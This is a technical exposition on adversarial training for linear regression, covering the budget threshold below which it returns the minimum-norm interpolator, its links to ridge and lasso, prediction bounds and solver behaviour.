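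Ridge regression and the lasso both have this weakness. Ridge adds λ‖β‖₂² to the mean squared error, and the lasso adds λ‖β‖₁. With one feature and x = y = 1, the three methods give these weights:

| Method | Weight | Penalty or budget 0.1 | Penalty or budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1/(1 + λ) | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Lasso | 1 − λ/2 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial training | 1 for δ < 1 | 1 | 1 |

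The contrast holds for any number of points. At an interpolator, the gradient of the squared error is zero but the slope of the penalty is not, so no interpolator of nonzero responses can minimize the ridge or lasso objective with λ > 0. Ridge and lasso approach interpolation only as λ goes to zero. Ridge then converges to the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator. The lasso can have several solutions when p > n, but the one the least angle regression algorithm computes converges to a minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator.

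The same effect occurs without an adversary. The square-root lasso, which minimizes the root mean squared error plus λ‖β‖₁, also interpolates for every λ below a positive threshold, because taking the root puts a kink in the loss at the exact fit.

### The theorem

With more than one point, the threshold depends on how expensive each response is to fit. Let β̂ be an interpolator with the smallest dual norm, and assume that the responses are not all zero. The relevant prices come from the dual problem:

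maximize α·y over α in ℝⁿ, subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1.

It has one variable αᵢ per training point. For any α that meets the constraint and any interpolator β,

α·y = α·Xβ = (Xᵀα)·β ≤ ‖Xᵀα‖ ‖β‖∗ ≤ ‖β‖∗.

So every such α gives a lower bound on the norm of every interpolator. Strong duality, a standard property of convex problems like this one, implies that the largest of these bounds equals the minimum norm, so α̂·y = ‖β̂‖∗ for any α̂ that solves the dual problem.

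**Theorem 1 (Ribeiro and colleagues).** Let X have full row rank. Then β̂ minimizes the adversarial training loss with budget δ > 0 if and only if

**δ ≤ δ̄ = 1/(n‖α̂‖_∞).**

When α̂ is unique, α̂ᵢ is the rate at which the smallest possible norm grows as yᵢ increases, which helps explain the formula for δ̄. At β̂ every error is zero, so each point has the same worst-case error, δ‖β̂‖∗. Suppose the model misses response i by a small amount t, in the direction that lowers the norm. The miss adds t to the worst-case error at that point. But the norm falls by about |α̂ᵢ|t, and because it appears in the worst-case error of all n points, this reduces their total by about nδ|α̂ᵢ|t. The net effect is a decrease only if nδ|α̂ᵢ| > 1. As δ grows, the point with the largest |α̂ᵢ| reaches this threshold first, at δ̄.

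The formula also shows that the threshold δ̄ does not depend on the scale of the responses. Doubling every response doubles β̂ but leaves α̂ and δ̄ unchanged. Doubling every input halves α̂ and doubles δ̄.

### Proof

The training loss has kinks, so the proof uses subgradients. A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of a plane that touches the graph there and never rises above it. The subgradients of the absolute value at zero are all the numbers from −1 to 1. A point minimizes a convex function exactly when zero is one of the subgradients there.

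1. The loss is the average of (|yᵢ − xᵢ·β| + δ‖β‖∗)². At β̂ each bracket equals δ‖β̂‖∗.
2. By the chain rule, the subgradients of the loss at β̂ are the vectors 2δ‖β̂‖∗ (Xᵀρ/n + δg). Here ρ is any vector with entries between −1 and 1, one for each kink, and g is any subgradient of the dual norm at β̂.
3. Zero is among them exactly when some allowed ρ and g satisfy g = −Xᵀρ/(nδ). Setting α = −ρ/(nδ) turns this into g = Xᵀα, with the requirement ‖α‖_∞ ≤ 1/(nδ).
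4. A vector g is a subgradient of the dual norm at β̂ exactly when ‖g‖ ≤ 1 and g·β̂ = ‖β̂‖∗. For g = Xᵀα, these conditions become ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1 and α·y = ‖β̂‖∗. They hold exactly when α solves the dual problem.
5. So β̂ minimizes the loss exactly when some dual solution satisfies ‖α‖_∞ ≤ 1/(nδ), which rearranges to δ ≤ 1/(n‖α‖_∞).

Full row rank enters only at the beginning, where it guarantees that an interpolator exists whatever the responses are.

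A more elementary argument proves half of the theorem and adds something to it. Take any weights β, with errors e = y − Xβ. The constraint on α̂ gives

‖β‖∗ ≥ α̂·Xβ = α̂·y − α̂·e ≥ ‖β̂‖∗ − ‖α̂‖_∞ Σ|eᵢ|.

The average worst-case error is (1/n)Σ|eᵢ| + δ‖β‖∗, so it is at least

δ‖β̂‖∗ + (1/n − δ‖α̂‖_∞) Σ|eᵢ|.

The mean of the squares is at least the square of the mean. When δ ≤ δ̄, the coefficient of Σ|eᵢ| is not negative, so no weights have a lower loss than β̂. When δ < δ̄, the coefficient is positive, so any weights with a nonzero error have a higher loss than β̂. Every minimizer is then an interpolator, and because an interpolator's loss increases with its dual norm, it has the smallest dual norm of all interpolators.

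### When the dual solution is not unique

The published proof treats α̂ as a single vector. If the dual problem has several solutions, step 5 works if any one of them is small enough, so the correct threshold uses the solution with the smallest ‖α̂‖_∞.

The choice of α̂ never matters for ℓ2 attacks, where α̂ is unique. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it can matter when the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator has fewer than n nonzero weights. For example, if the data rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0) and y = (1, 0), the dual problem maximizes α₁ subject to |α₁| ≤ 1 and |α₂| ≤ 2, so every vector (1, a) with |a| ≤ 2 solves it. The formula gives 1/4 for (1, 2) and 1/2 for (1, 0).

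Computing the loss directly shows which is right. For weights (b, 0, 0) it is half of (1 − b + δb)² + (δb)², and its slope at the exact fit b = 1 is δ(2δ − 1). The slope is positive only when δ exceeds 1/2, so only then does reducing b from 1 lower the loss. A solver that returned (1, 2) would therefore understate the threshold by half. Such ties are unusual with noisy responses.

The minimum-norm interpolator may also not be unique, but all minimum-norm interpolators have the same dual norm and hence the same training loss, so they all minimize the loss for budgets up to δ̄.

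### The ℓ2 formula and bounds for other norms

Under ℓ2 attacks the dual problem has an explicit solution. With β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y as before, let

α̂ = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y / ‖β̂‖₂.

Then Xᵀα̂ = β̂/‖β̂‖₂, which has length 1 and so meets the constraint. Also,

α̂·y = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y / ‖β̂‖₂ = ‖β̂‖₂² / ‖β̂‖₂ = ‖β̂‖₂,

so α̂ reaches the maximum. The threshold is

**δ̄ = ‖β̂‖₂ / (n‖(XXᵀ)⁻¹y‖_∞).**

Computing the threshold requires solving one n × n linear system, which is no more work than finding the interpolator. If the training inputs are orthogonal and have length 1, the formula reduces to ‖y‖₂/(n‖y‖_∞). This lies between 1/n, when a single response dominates, and 1/√n, when all responses have the same size. An outlier in the responses therefore lowers the threshold.

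The ℓ2 formula uses the inputs only through their inner products, so it carries over to kernel methods, which are linear models on a possibly infinite list of derived features. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker perturb those features directly and obtain the worst-case squared error (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the norm of the fitted function f. This has the same form as the linear loss. Replacing XXᵀ with the matrix K of inner products between training points, if K is invertible, gives the threshold

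√(yᵀK⁻¹y) / (n‖K⁻¹y‖_∞).

When the points are nearly orthogonal with length 1, this threshold is at most about 1/√n. Ribeiro and colleagues' default budget for clean data is also proportional to 1/√n, so in that case whether the fitted function interpolates depends on the constant of proportionality.

Under ℓ∞ attacks the dual problem is a linear program, and the threshold has no such formula. For a rough range, Ribeiro and colleagues derive bounds from the singular values σ₁(X) ≥ … ≥ σₙ(X):

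- under ℓ∞ attacks, σₙ(X)/√p ≤ nδ̄ ≤ √p σ₁(X);
- under ℓ2 attacks, σₙ(X) ≤ nδ̄ ≤ √p σ₁(X).

The lower bounds come from the constraint ‖Xᵀα̂‖ ≤ 1, because Xᵀ cannot shrink a vector by more than its smallest singular value allows. The upper bounds come from the inequality

‖β̂‖∗ = α̂·y ≤ ‖α̂‖_∞ ‖y‖₁,

which rearranges to nδ̄ ≤ ‖Xβ̂‖₁/‖β̂‖∗. Since Xβ̂ has only n entries, √n can replace √p in both upper bounds.

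Even so, the bounds are wide. For 60 points with 200 independent standard normal features, the singular values range from about 6.4 to 21.9, so the sharper ℓ2 bounds place δ̄ between about 0.11 and 2.8.

### A worked example with two training points

Let the training inputs be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with responses 1 and 2. Every interpolator has the form (1, 2, c), and c = 0 gives the smallest ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. Both kinds of adversarial training therefore return (1, 2, 0) when the budget is small enough.

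Under ℓ∞ attacks, the dual problem maximizes α₁ + 2α₂ subject to |α₁| ≤ 1 and |α₂| ≤ 1. The solution is α̂ = (1, 1), so δ̄ = 1/(2 × 1) = 1/2.

XXᵀ is the identity matrix, so (XXᵀ)⁻¹y = (1, 2). Under ℓ2 attacks, the interpolator has norm √5, and δ̄ = √5/(2 × 2) ≈ 0.559.

For large enough budgets the solution is zero. This happens from ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁ upward, which is 2/3 under ℓ∞ attacks and √5/3 ≈ 0.745 under ℓ2 attacks. In between, minimizing the loss directly gives these solutions:

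| δ | Solution under ℓ∞ attacks | Solution under ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| just above 0.5 | about (0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| 0.6 | (0, 0.38, 0) | (1, 1.85, 0) |
| 0.7 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1.50, 0) |
| 0.75 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The ℓ∞ solution jumps. At δ = 1/2 exactly, every point (1 − t, 2 − t, 0) with t between 0 and 1 has the same loss. Both errors equal t, the ℓ1 norm is 3 − 2t, and each worst-case error is

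t + (3 − 2t)/2 = 1.5,

whatever t is. A slightly larger budget breaks the tie in favor of the smallest norm, which is at t = 1. The training error goes from 0 to 1 at both points at once.

When δ is above 1/2, the first weight stays at zero and the second is (2 − 3δ)/(δ² + (1 − δ)²) until it reaches zero at δ = 2/3.

The ℓ2 solution changes continuously at its threshold. In this case α̂ = (1, 2)/√5, so a small change in the second response changes the minimum norm twice as much as the same change in the first. When δ exceeds 0.559, the model begins to miss the second response, but it still fits the first exactly until δ is about 0.72.

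The proof explains the difference. At δ = δ̄, weights with nonzero errors can tie with β̂ only if all the errors have the same size, since otherwise the mean squared error exceeds the square of the mean absolute error. A tie also requires every point with a nonzero error to have the largest |α̂ᵢ|, so all the |α̂ᵢ| must be equal. They are equal in the ℓ∞ example and whenever there is only one training point. On ordinary noisy data they are not, so the training error rises continuously from zero as the budget passes δ̄.

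This example also exposes a mistake in the 2022 preprint, which gave explicit budgets below which adversarial training must interpolate. The preprint claimed that, for any attack norm, every δ below the smallest nonzero absolute value in X is safe. That value is 1 here, but the true thresholds are 0.5 and 0.559. The preprint's sharper bound for ℓ2 attacks is also 1, so it fails too. The mistake comes from treating the points one at a time. Each point alone would have a threshold of 1, but in a joint fit, the weight that fits one response also increases the error the attacker can cause at the other point. This effect is the source of the factor 1/n in Theorem 1.

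### The abrupt transition in experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the theorem on 60 training points with 200 independent standard normal features and noisy linear responses. They fitted each model over a wide range of budgets, repeated the experiment five times, and plotted the training error against 1/δ. As the ridge and lasso penalties shrink, their training error declines steadily but never reaches zero. But under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, the error of adversarial training drops abruptly to the limit of numerical precision at the value of δ̄ that the formula predicts.

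The plots show the error on a logarithmic scale, where any error that reaches exactly zero at a positive budget appears to drop suddenly, even if the weights change continuously. So "abrupt" should mean that exact interpolation begins at a positive budget, not necessarily that the weights jump as they do in the two-point ℓ∞ example.

The same transition appeared in three other settings:

- simulated features that are noisy measurements of a single hidden variable;
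- random Fourier features of a diabetes dataset, which are cosines of random combinations of ten patient measurements;
- the wheat genomes, with genetic markers as features.

The preprint reports the most overparameterized wheat case, with 252 wheat lines for training and 16,000 markers. It also varies the number of features while holding the budget fixed, using 100 training points and budgets from 0.01 to 0.5. The training error again collapses abruptly as features are added, as would happen if δ̄ rose past the chosen budget.

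These experiments relied on a general-purpose convex solver; Ribeiro and colleagues later wrote faster, specialized ones.

### How the threshold changes with the number of features

Ribeiro and colleagues held n at 60 and computed the threshold δ̄ for increasing p. With independent normal features, δ̄ rises with p/n for both attack norms.

A short calculation suggests how to read the ℓ2 curve. When p is much larger than n, the training inputs are nearly orthogonal with squared length p, so XXᵀ is close to p times the identity. The formula then becomes

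δ̄ ≈ √p ‖y‖₂/(n‖y‖_∞).

The largest of 60 roughly normal responses is typically about 2.6 standard deviations from zero, which gives δ̄ ≈ 0.05√p. The typical input has length √p, so the threshold keeps growing with p, but its ratio to the input's length levels off at about 5 percent.

More training points, by contrast, narrow the range of budgets that return the interpolator. With 60,000 normal responses and still far more features than points, the largest such budget is only about 0.1 percent of the input's length by the same estimate.

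The threshold δ̄ appears to fall as p grows only for the random Fourier features. Each of these features is at most √(2/p) in size, so the entries of the input shrink too, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that the inputs shrink faster than the threshold. Relative to the size of the input, δ̄ rises in all the examples for which they make this comparison.

There is another difficulty with such curves. Adding features changes the input that the attacker perturbs, so two points on one curve describe different attacks. A model of random projections avoids this. The original input x keeps a fixed 1,000 dimensions, and the linear model sees only Sx, a vector of p random combinations of its entries. The attacker perturbs x itself. The effective weights on x are then Sᵀβ, and the worst-case squared error is

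(|y − x·Sᵀβ| + δ‖Sᵀβ‖∗)².

For attack budgets up to a threshold δ̄, adversarial training again returns an interpolator, this time the one that minimizes ‖Sᵀβ‖∗. For ℓ2 attacks, the threshold has the same form as before, with each training input replaced by its projection onto the span of the rows of S. In the simulations, δ̄ still increases with the number of projections. The attack stays the same as projections are added, so the increase can't be due to larger inputs.

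### What a high threshold implies for new data

Because β̂ solves the training problem at budget δ̄, a high threshold sounds like a guarantee of robustness. Ribeiro and colleagues make the connection precise with a bound on new data. If the attacker there has budget δ_test, in the same norm as in training, then

√R_adv(β̂) − √R(β̂) ≤ (δ_test/δ̄) × √(training loss of β̂ at budget δ̄).

Although the bound contains the ratio δ_test/δ̄, the threshold δ̄ cancels because the training loss of β̂ at budget δ̄ is δ̄²‖β̂‖∗². The bound therefore reduces to the earlier upper bound on adversarial risk, √R_adv(β̂) ≤ √R(β̂) + δ_test‖β̂‖∗, and a higher threshold does not directly tighten it.

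The threshold does carry information, by a different route. The inequality behind the upper bounds on δ̄ can also be written as

‖β̂‖∗ ≤ (average of |yᵢ|)/δ̄,

so a high threshold relative to the responses certifies that the interpolator's weights are small. A related bound applies when the responses are xᵢ·θ plus noise εᵢ:

‖β̂‖∗ ≤ ‖θ‖∗ + (average of |εᵢ|)/δ̄.

Fitting noise can thus raise the norm above that of the true weights by at most the average absolute noise divided by δ̄. In simulations with δ_test set to 1 percent of the typical input size, the minimum-norm interpolators became more robust to matched attacks as features were added. For an ℓ∞ attack on the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator, the corresponding bound has an extra factor of √p, so it is much weaker.

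The bounds also imply that an interpolator with a large norm must have a low threshold. In the earlier example with 1,000 noisy training points, one strong feature and a million faint ones, the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator has norm 10, although the true weights have norm 1. The average absolute noise is about 0.25, so δ̄ is at most 0.25/(10 − 1) ≈ 0.028. The exact ℓ2 formula gives roughly 0.009, less than 1 percent of the typical input length of 1.4.

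Adversarial training with any budget up to 0.009 returns exactly this interpolator. An attacker with a budget of 0.009 can shift its predictions by 0.09. This shift alone adds roughly 0.008 to the squared error, about 40 times the interpolator's excess clean risk.

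## Larger budgets in regression and accuracy on new data

Once the budget exceeds δ̄, adversarial training no longer fits every training response exactly. The weights shrink as the budget grows, and at or above a second threshold they are all zero.

### The budget at which the weights reach zero

Suppose the weights start at zero and move to some small β. To first order, the training loss changes by

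(2/n)(δ‖y‖₁‖β‖∗ − y·Xβ).

The first term is the damage from the attack and the second is the gain from a better fit. Among weights with a given dual norm, the largest possible gain is y·Xβ = ‖Xᵀy‖‖β‖∗. Since the loss is convex, zero is the solution exactly when no small step lowers it. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this happens if and only if

**δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁.**

The right-hand side is the attack norm of a weighted average of the training inputs. Inputs with negative responses have their sign reversed, and inputs with large responses count for more. An attacker with this budget can move that average to the origin. With a single training point, this threshold equals δ̄.

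The lasso also sets every weight to zero once its penalty reaches a threshold, λ = 2‖Xᵀy‖_∞/n. That threshold doubles when the responses double, whereas the adversarial threshold stays the same. Ridge regression has no such threshold, because its penalty ‖β‖₂² is flat at zero and can't cancel the initial gain from fitting. The ℓ2 adversarial objective does have one, because it contains the unsquared norm ‖β‖₂, which isn't flat at zero. On the diabetes data, with ten measurements for each of 442 patients, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ridge weights decay gradually as the penalty increases, while the weights from ℓ2 adversarial training all collapse to zero near δ = 0.3.

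### Resemblance to lasso and ridge

Between the two thresholds, adversarial training often gives solutions similar to those of familiar methods. On the diabetes data, for example, the weights from ℓ∞ adversarial training follow almost the same curves as lasso weights when both are plotted against their ℓ1 norm. Both methods set some weights exactly to zero because the ℓ1 norm has a kink wherever a weight is zero.

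The expanded training loss shows where the resemblance comes from:

mean of eᵢ² + 2δ‖β‖∗ × (mean of |eᵢ|) + δ²‖β‖∗².

If the mean absolute error were a constant c, the middle term would be an ordinary penalty on the dual norm. It is locally constant under a condition on the signs of the errors. Let s be the vector of those signs at the solution, and suppose that no error is zero and Xᵀs = 0. Then Σ|eᵢ| = s·(y − Xβ) = s·y for all nearby β, and the solution also minimizes

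mean of eᵢ² + (δ‖β‖∗ + c)², with c = s·y/n.

Ribeiro and colleagues give simpler sufficient conditions: the responses are positive, every feature has mean zero over the training set, and ‖β̂‖∗ is at most the smallest |yᵢ|/‖xᵢ‖. The last condition keeps the predictions from exceeding the responses, so every sign is +1.

Matching the gradients then gives the equivalent penalties:

- for ℓ∞ attacks, the lasso with λ = 2δ(c + δ‖β̂‖₁);
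- for ℓ2 attacks, ridge regression with λ = δ² + δc/‖β̂‖₂.

Both depend on the solution, so nobody can convert a budget into a penalty in advance. The ridge formula also explains the collapse on the diabetes data. As ‖β̂‖₂ goes to zero, the equivalent λ goes to infinity, so a finite budget can shrink all the coefficients to zero, while ridge regression would need an infinite penalty to do so.

The exact match never occurs when the model can interpolate. If Xᵀs = 0, then s·Xβ = 0 for every β, so the errors satisfy s·e = s·y. Since s·y is positive, no weights can make all the errors zero. If X has full row rank, as in the theorem on δ̄, then Xᵀs = 0 is impossible.

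Ribeiro and colleagues extend the comparison with a large-sample argument. If the features are distributed symmetrically around zero, the entries of Xᵀs/n approach zero as n grows, and the condition nearly holds. This is convincing when n is much larger than p, as in the diabetes data. When p > n, a rough calculation suggests that the argument is weaker for ℓ2 attacks than for ℓ∞ attacks. If the features have variance one and the signs are treated as unrelated to them, each entry of Xᵀs/n is about 1/√n in size. The largest entry, which matters for ℓ∞ attacks, can still be small, but the Euclidean length is about √(p/n), which exceeds 1, so the resemblance to ridge is the less reliable of the two. In the earlier two-point example, ridge regression shrinks both weights by the same proportion, while ℓ2 adversarial training first shrinks only the larger one.

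### A budget that does not depend on the noise

Suppose the responses are yᵢ = xᵢ·θ + εᵢ, with fixed inputs, true weights θ and noise εᵢ. One measure of accuracy is the in-sample prediction error,

(1/n)‖X(β̂ − θ)‖₂²,

the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the noiseless responses at the training inputs. It measures how well the model would predict a fresh set of responses at the same inputs.

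For ℓ∞ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that whenever

**δ > δ\* = 3‖Xᵀε‖_∞/‖ε‖₁,**

the in-sample prediction error is at most

8δ‖θ‖₁ (m + 10δ‖θ‖₁), where m = ‖ε‖₁/n is the average absolute noise.

The corresponding lasso result requires λ > λ\* = 3‖Xᵀε‖_∞/n and bounds the error by 8λ‖θ‖₁. The lasso threshold λ\* equals the adversarial threshold δ\* multiplied by the noise level m, so doubling the noise doubles λ\* but does not change δ\*. An analyst therefore has to know or estimate the noise level to set the lasso penalty by this rule, but not to set the adversarial budget.

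This is possible because the middle term of the training loss penalizes the ℓ1 norm at a rate of 2δ times the mean absolute error. Noisier data have larger errors, so the effective penalty rises automatically with the noise. The square-root lasso has the same advantage. Both methods minimize the worst case of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂ over perturbations Δ of the data matrix. Adversarial training limits the size of each row of Δ (one data point), while the square-root lasso limits the size of each column (one feature).

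Because δ does not depend on the noise level, the bound contains the term 80δ²‖θ‖₁², which stays the same however small the noise is. The lasso bound has no such term, because λ can shrink with the noise.

If the noise is normal and no entry of X exceeds M in absolute value, a budget proportional to M√(log p / n) satisfies the condition with high probability. For independent features of variance one, δ\* is about 5.3√(log p / n). The constants are too large to use unchanged, because with 60 points and 200 such features, δ\* is about 1.4, more than a feature's standard deviation.

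In practice the budget is smaller. The noise ε is unknown, but its scale cancels in δ\*, so standard normal random numbers ξ can replace it. In the 2024 paper on solvers, Ribeiro and colleagues drop the factor of 3 and set the default budget to the 95th percentile of ‖Xᵀξ‖_∞/‖ξ‖₁, which a short simulation can estimate. This ratio is the zero-solution threshold for responses equal to ξ, so if the responses were pure normal noise, training with the default budget would return zero weights 95 percent of the time. For the same 60 points and 200 features, the default is roughly 0.6.

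### The guarantee starts after interpolation ends

The prediction bound might seem to cover the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator, since adversarial training returns it for every budget up to δ̄. It would, if δ\* were below δ̄. Ribeiro and colleagues rule this out for large n by contradiction:

1. Suppose δ\* is below δ̄. Training with a budget between the two returns the interpolator, and the prediction bound applies to it.
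2. An interpolator reproduces the noise exactly, so X(β̂ − θ) = ε. Its in-sample prediction error is the average squared noise, which is about σ² for noise of variance σ².
3. With a budget of order √(log p / n), the bound goes to zero as n grows, provided that log p grows more slowly than n and that M and ‖θ‖₁ stay bounded.
4. For large enough n the bound is below σ², which is impossible.

With the constants in the theorem, "large enough" is very large. For normal noise, 10,000 features of variance one and ‖θ‖₁ = σ, the contradiction appears only at about 42,000 training points, and by then the model is no longer overparameterized. A more direct comparison of the two budgets does much better. The previous section gave the upper bound

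‖β̂‖₁ ≤ ‖θ‖₁ + m/δ̄.

A lower bound follows from X(β̂ − θ) = ε, because

‖ε‖₂² = (Xᵀε)·(β̂ − θ) ≤ ‖Xᵀε‖_∞ (‖β̂‖₁ + ‖θ‖₁).

Here ‖ε‖₂² is at least nm², and ‖Xᵀε‖_∞ equals δ\*nm/3 by the definition of δ\*. So ‖β̂‖₁ + ‖θ‖₁ ≥ 3m/δ\*, and combining the two bounds gives

m/δ̄ ≥ 3m/δ\* − 2‖θ‖₁.

If δ\*‖θ‖₁ < m, the right-hand side exceeds m/δ\*, so δ̄ < δ\*. In the case with 10,000 features, this requires only about 400 training points. If the responses are pure noise (θ = 0), δ̄ is at most a third of δ\* for any n. To get this guarantee on noisy data with a modest signal, an analyst has to choose a budget at which the model no longer interpolates.

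### Faster rates when few weights matter

The bound above shrinks like 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as much data. In *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, Xie and Huo (2024) obtain a rate of order 1/n by assuming that only s of the p true weights are nonzero. They also assume a restricted eigenvalue condition, which requires ‖Xv‖₂ ≥ γ√n‖v‖₂ for some γ > 0 and every v that has at least a quarter of its ℓ1 norm on some set of s features. When p > n, the data contain no information about θ along nonzero vectors v with Xv = 0, and the condition excludes such vectors when they are concentrated on a few features.

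With normal noise, features scaled to a mean square of at most one, and a budget of about 5.5√(log p / n), the in-sample prediction error is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

**(s log p / n) × max{9m²/γ², 164‖θ‖₂²}.**

No estimator can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case over all weight vectors with s nonzero entries. The lasso and the square-root lasso achieve the same rate. As before, the budget does not depend on the noise level, and the bound has a term, 164‖θ‖₂², that does not go to zero as the noise does.

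Xie and Huo tested the 1/n rate on simulated data with 500 features, eight of them relevant, and 50 to 400 training points. On logarithmic axes, the prediction error fell with a slope of about −1, which matches that rate. But the constants in the theorem are too large for it to indicate the size of the error. At n = 400, its bound on half the prediction error is above 15,000, while always predicting zero would give about 2 if the features are uncorrelated with variance one.

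Attacks can also be designed to match a known grouping of the features, such as genes that act in the same pathway. The attacker's perturbation has a limited ℓ2 length within each group, and adversarial training then tends to keep or drop whole groups of weights. If the nonzero weights lie in g of L groups, which together contain k features, the rate is (k + g log L)/n. In the simulation, the eight relevant features filled two of 125 groups of four, so k + g log L ≈ 18 replaces s log p ≈ 50, although a larger constant factor cancels most of the gain. In the experiments, group training had lower error at every sample size.

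### Why the solution to an adversarial problem can be fragile

The minimum dual-norm interpolator minimizes the worst-case training loss for every budget up to δ̄, but Hao and Zhang's theorem shows that its adversarial risk can diverge. The earlier bound on new data doesn't rule this out, because δ̄ cancels and the bound only guarantees that √R_adv(β̂) is within δ_test‖β̂‖∗ of √R(β̂).

Two datasets can have the same guarantee but different thresholds δ̄. For example, with four orthogonal training inputs of length 1, the responses (1, 1, 1, 1) give a minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator with norm 2 and δ̄ = 0.5. The responses (2, 0, 0, 0) also give an interpolator with norm 2, but δ̄ = 0.25. The bound is 2δ_test in both cases.

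The bound can be fairly tight. In the earlier example with a million faint features, where the interpolator has norm 10, an ℓ2 attack with δ_test = 0.005 raises the square root of the risk by about 0.041, close to the bound of 0.050. Training against this attack changes nothing, since 0.005 is below the example's δ̄ of about 0.009.

The table compares the interpolator with two alternatives on the same data. The weights in the middle row are an approximate solution to the optimality conditions that treats the faint features of different points as exactly orthogonal. The risks include the unavoidable noise variance of 0.1.

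| Weights | ℓ2 norm | Worst-case training loss, δ = 0.005 | Adversarial risk, δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator (any training budget up to 0.009) | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.128 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training with budget 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| True weights | 1 | 0.103 | 0.103 |

On the training set, the interpolator's worst-case loss is about a fortieth of the true weights' loss. The interpolator memorizes the noise, which removes an error of 0.1 but requires a larger norm. At this budget, the larger norm adds only 0.0025 to the loss. On new data, memorizing the noise doesn't help, and the larger norm still increases the worst-case loss. An optimal solution to an adversarial training problem is therefore not guaranteed to be robust when the budget is small and the responses are noisy.

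A large interpolator norm implies a low threshold δ̄. So whenever the norm diverges while the true weights and the noise stay bounded, as in Hao and Zhang's theorem, δ̄ goes to zero.

When an ℓ∞ attacker faces the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator, the mismatched bound of Ribeiro and colleagues becomes √p δ_test‖β̂‖₂ after the same cancellation. For weights spread over many features, √p‖β̂‖₂ is only slightly larger than the ℓ1 norm. In the example above, it is 10,000 and the ℓ1 norm is about 8,000. An attacker who moves each feature by 0.00001, a hundredth of a faint feature's standard deviation, shifts the prediction by about 0.08.

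### Choosing the training budget

Training with a larger budget than the attacker's can lower adversarial risk. In the table, training with the attacker's budget gives an adversarial risk of 0.128, while a budget ten times as large gives 0.104, close to the 0.103 of the true weights. The larger budget barely affects clean accuracy, since both models have an excess clean risk of about 0.0002. Ribeiro and colleagues also observe in their own experiments that the best training budget is not always the test budget, though they give no figures for the difference.

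In Ribeiro and colleagues' wheat experiments, a training budget above δ̄ could also improve predictions on test data that had not been attacked. Each feature records whether one position in the genome differs from a reference value. They drew between 1,000 and 16,000 positions at random, repeated the experiment five times, and tested the models on the 252 wheat lines left out of training. With 1,000 features, ℓ∞ adversarial training at its best budget clearly outperformed the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator, so the best budget was above δ̄. The tuned lasso did about as well as adversarial training. As the number of features increased, the gap between the tuned methods and the interpolator nearly closed, so a budget above δ̄ offered little benefit. The same happened with ridge regression, ℓ2 adversarial training and the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator.

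On these data, the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator was more accurate than the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator when there were 1,000 features, but less accurate when there were many more.

These comparisons use grid search to tune the budget, which gives up the main attraction of δ\*. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also tried a budget of 0.5‖Xᵀξ‖_∞/‖ξ‖₁ on the wheat data, with random normal ξ, and found it comparable to a lasso tuned by cross-validation. They chose the factor 0.5 by experiment after finding 3 too conservative, so this test still involved some tuning. With the later default budget, they report that ℓ∞ adversarial training explained 35 percent of the variance in the wheat trait (interquartile range 27 to 46), against 38 percent for the cross-validated lasso (27 to 41). These ranges overlap too much to show that either method is more accurate.

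Under attack, with a budget of 0.2 at test time, adversarial training with the default budget beat the cross-validated lasso on each of seven other regression datasets. The R² values ranged from 0.64 against 0.61 on diamond prices to 0.18 against −0.37 on the ages of abalone. However, cross-validation had tuned the lasso for accuracy on clean data, so the comparison doesn't test a lasso with a penalty chosen for robustness.

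## Algorithms for adversarially trained regression

The training loss in regression is convex but awkward to minimize, because solutions tend to lie at points where it is not differentiable. For attack budgets below δ̄, every training error is zero at the solution, and under ℓ∞ attacks many weights are usually zero too.

### Why constant steps need not settle

Gradient descent on the clean squared loss slows down by itself near an exact fit, because the gradient shrinks along with the errors. The adversarial loss has no such brake. With one training point x = y = 1 and δ = 0.5, it is

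(|1 − β| + 0.5|β|)²,

which is smallest at the exact fit β = 1. The slope is −0.5 just below that point and 1.5 just above it. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent first passes β = 1 after 14 steps. It then settles into a cycle through roughly 0.86, 0.92, 0.98 and 1.03. A step size ten times smaller makes the cycle about ten times narrower, but gradient descent then needs about ten times as many steps to get there.

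Starting at the solution doesn't help either. Zero is one of the subgradients there, but the algorithm computes its subgradient from the signs of the errors. If the code sets the sign of a zero error to 0, the slope is 0.5 and the next step leaves the solution. To get a slope of zero, the "sign" would have to be 0.5, or in general nδα̂ᵢ for point i, where α̂ is the dual solution that determines δ̄. But α̂ is not available to the algorithm.

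Shrinking the step size over time gives convergence, but it is slow. The standard guarantee for convex functions with kinks is that the excess loss falls like 1/√k after k steps, so cutting it tenfold can take a hundred times as many steps.

### Alternating between attacks and weight updates

Adversarial training of neural networks usually alternates between computing a perturbation for each input at the current weights and taking a gradient step on the loss at the perturbed inputs, treating the perturbations as fixed. For a linear model with exact perturbations, this is a subgradient method on the closed-form loss.

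Under an ℓ∞ attack, the perturbed input is x − δ sign(e) sign(β) and the error there is sign(e)(|e| + δ‖β‖₁). With the perturbation fixed, the gradient of the squared error is

−2 × (perturbed error) × (perturbed input) = 2(|e| + δ‖β‖₁)(δ sign(β) − sign(e) x).

Differentiating (|e| + δ‖β‖₁)² directly gives the same vector.

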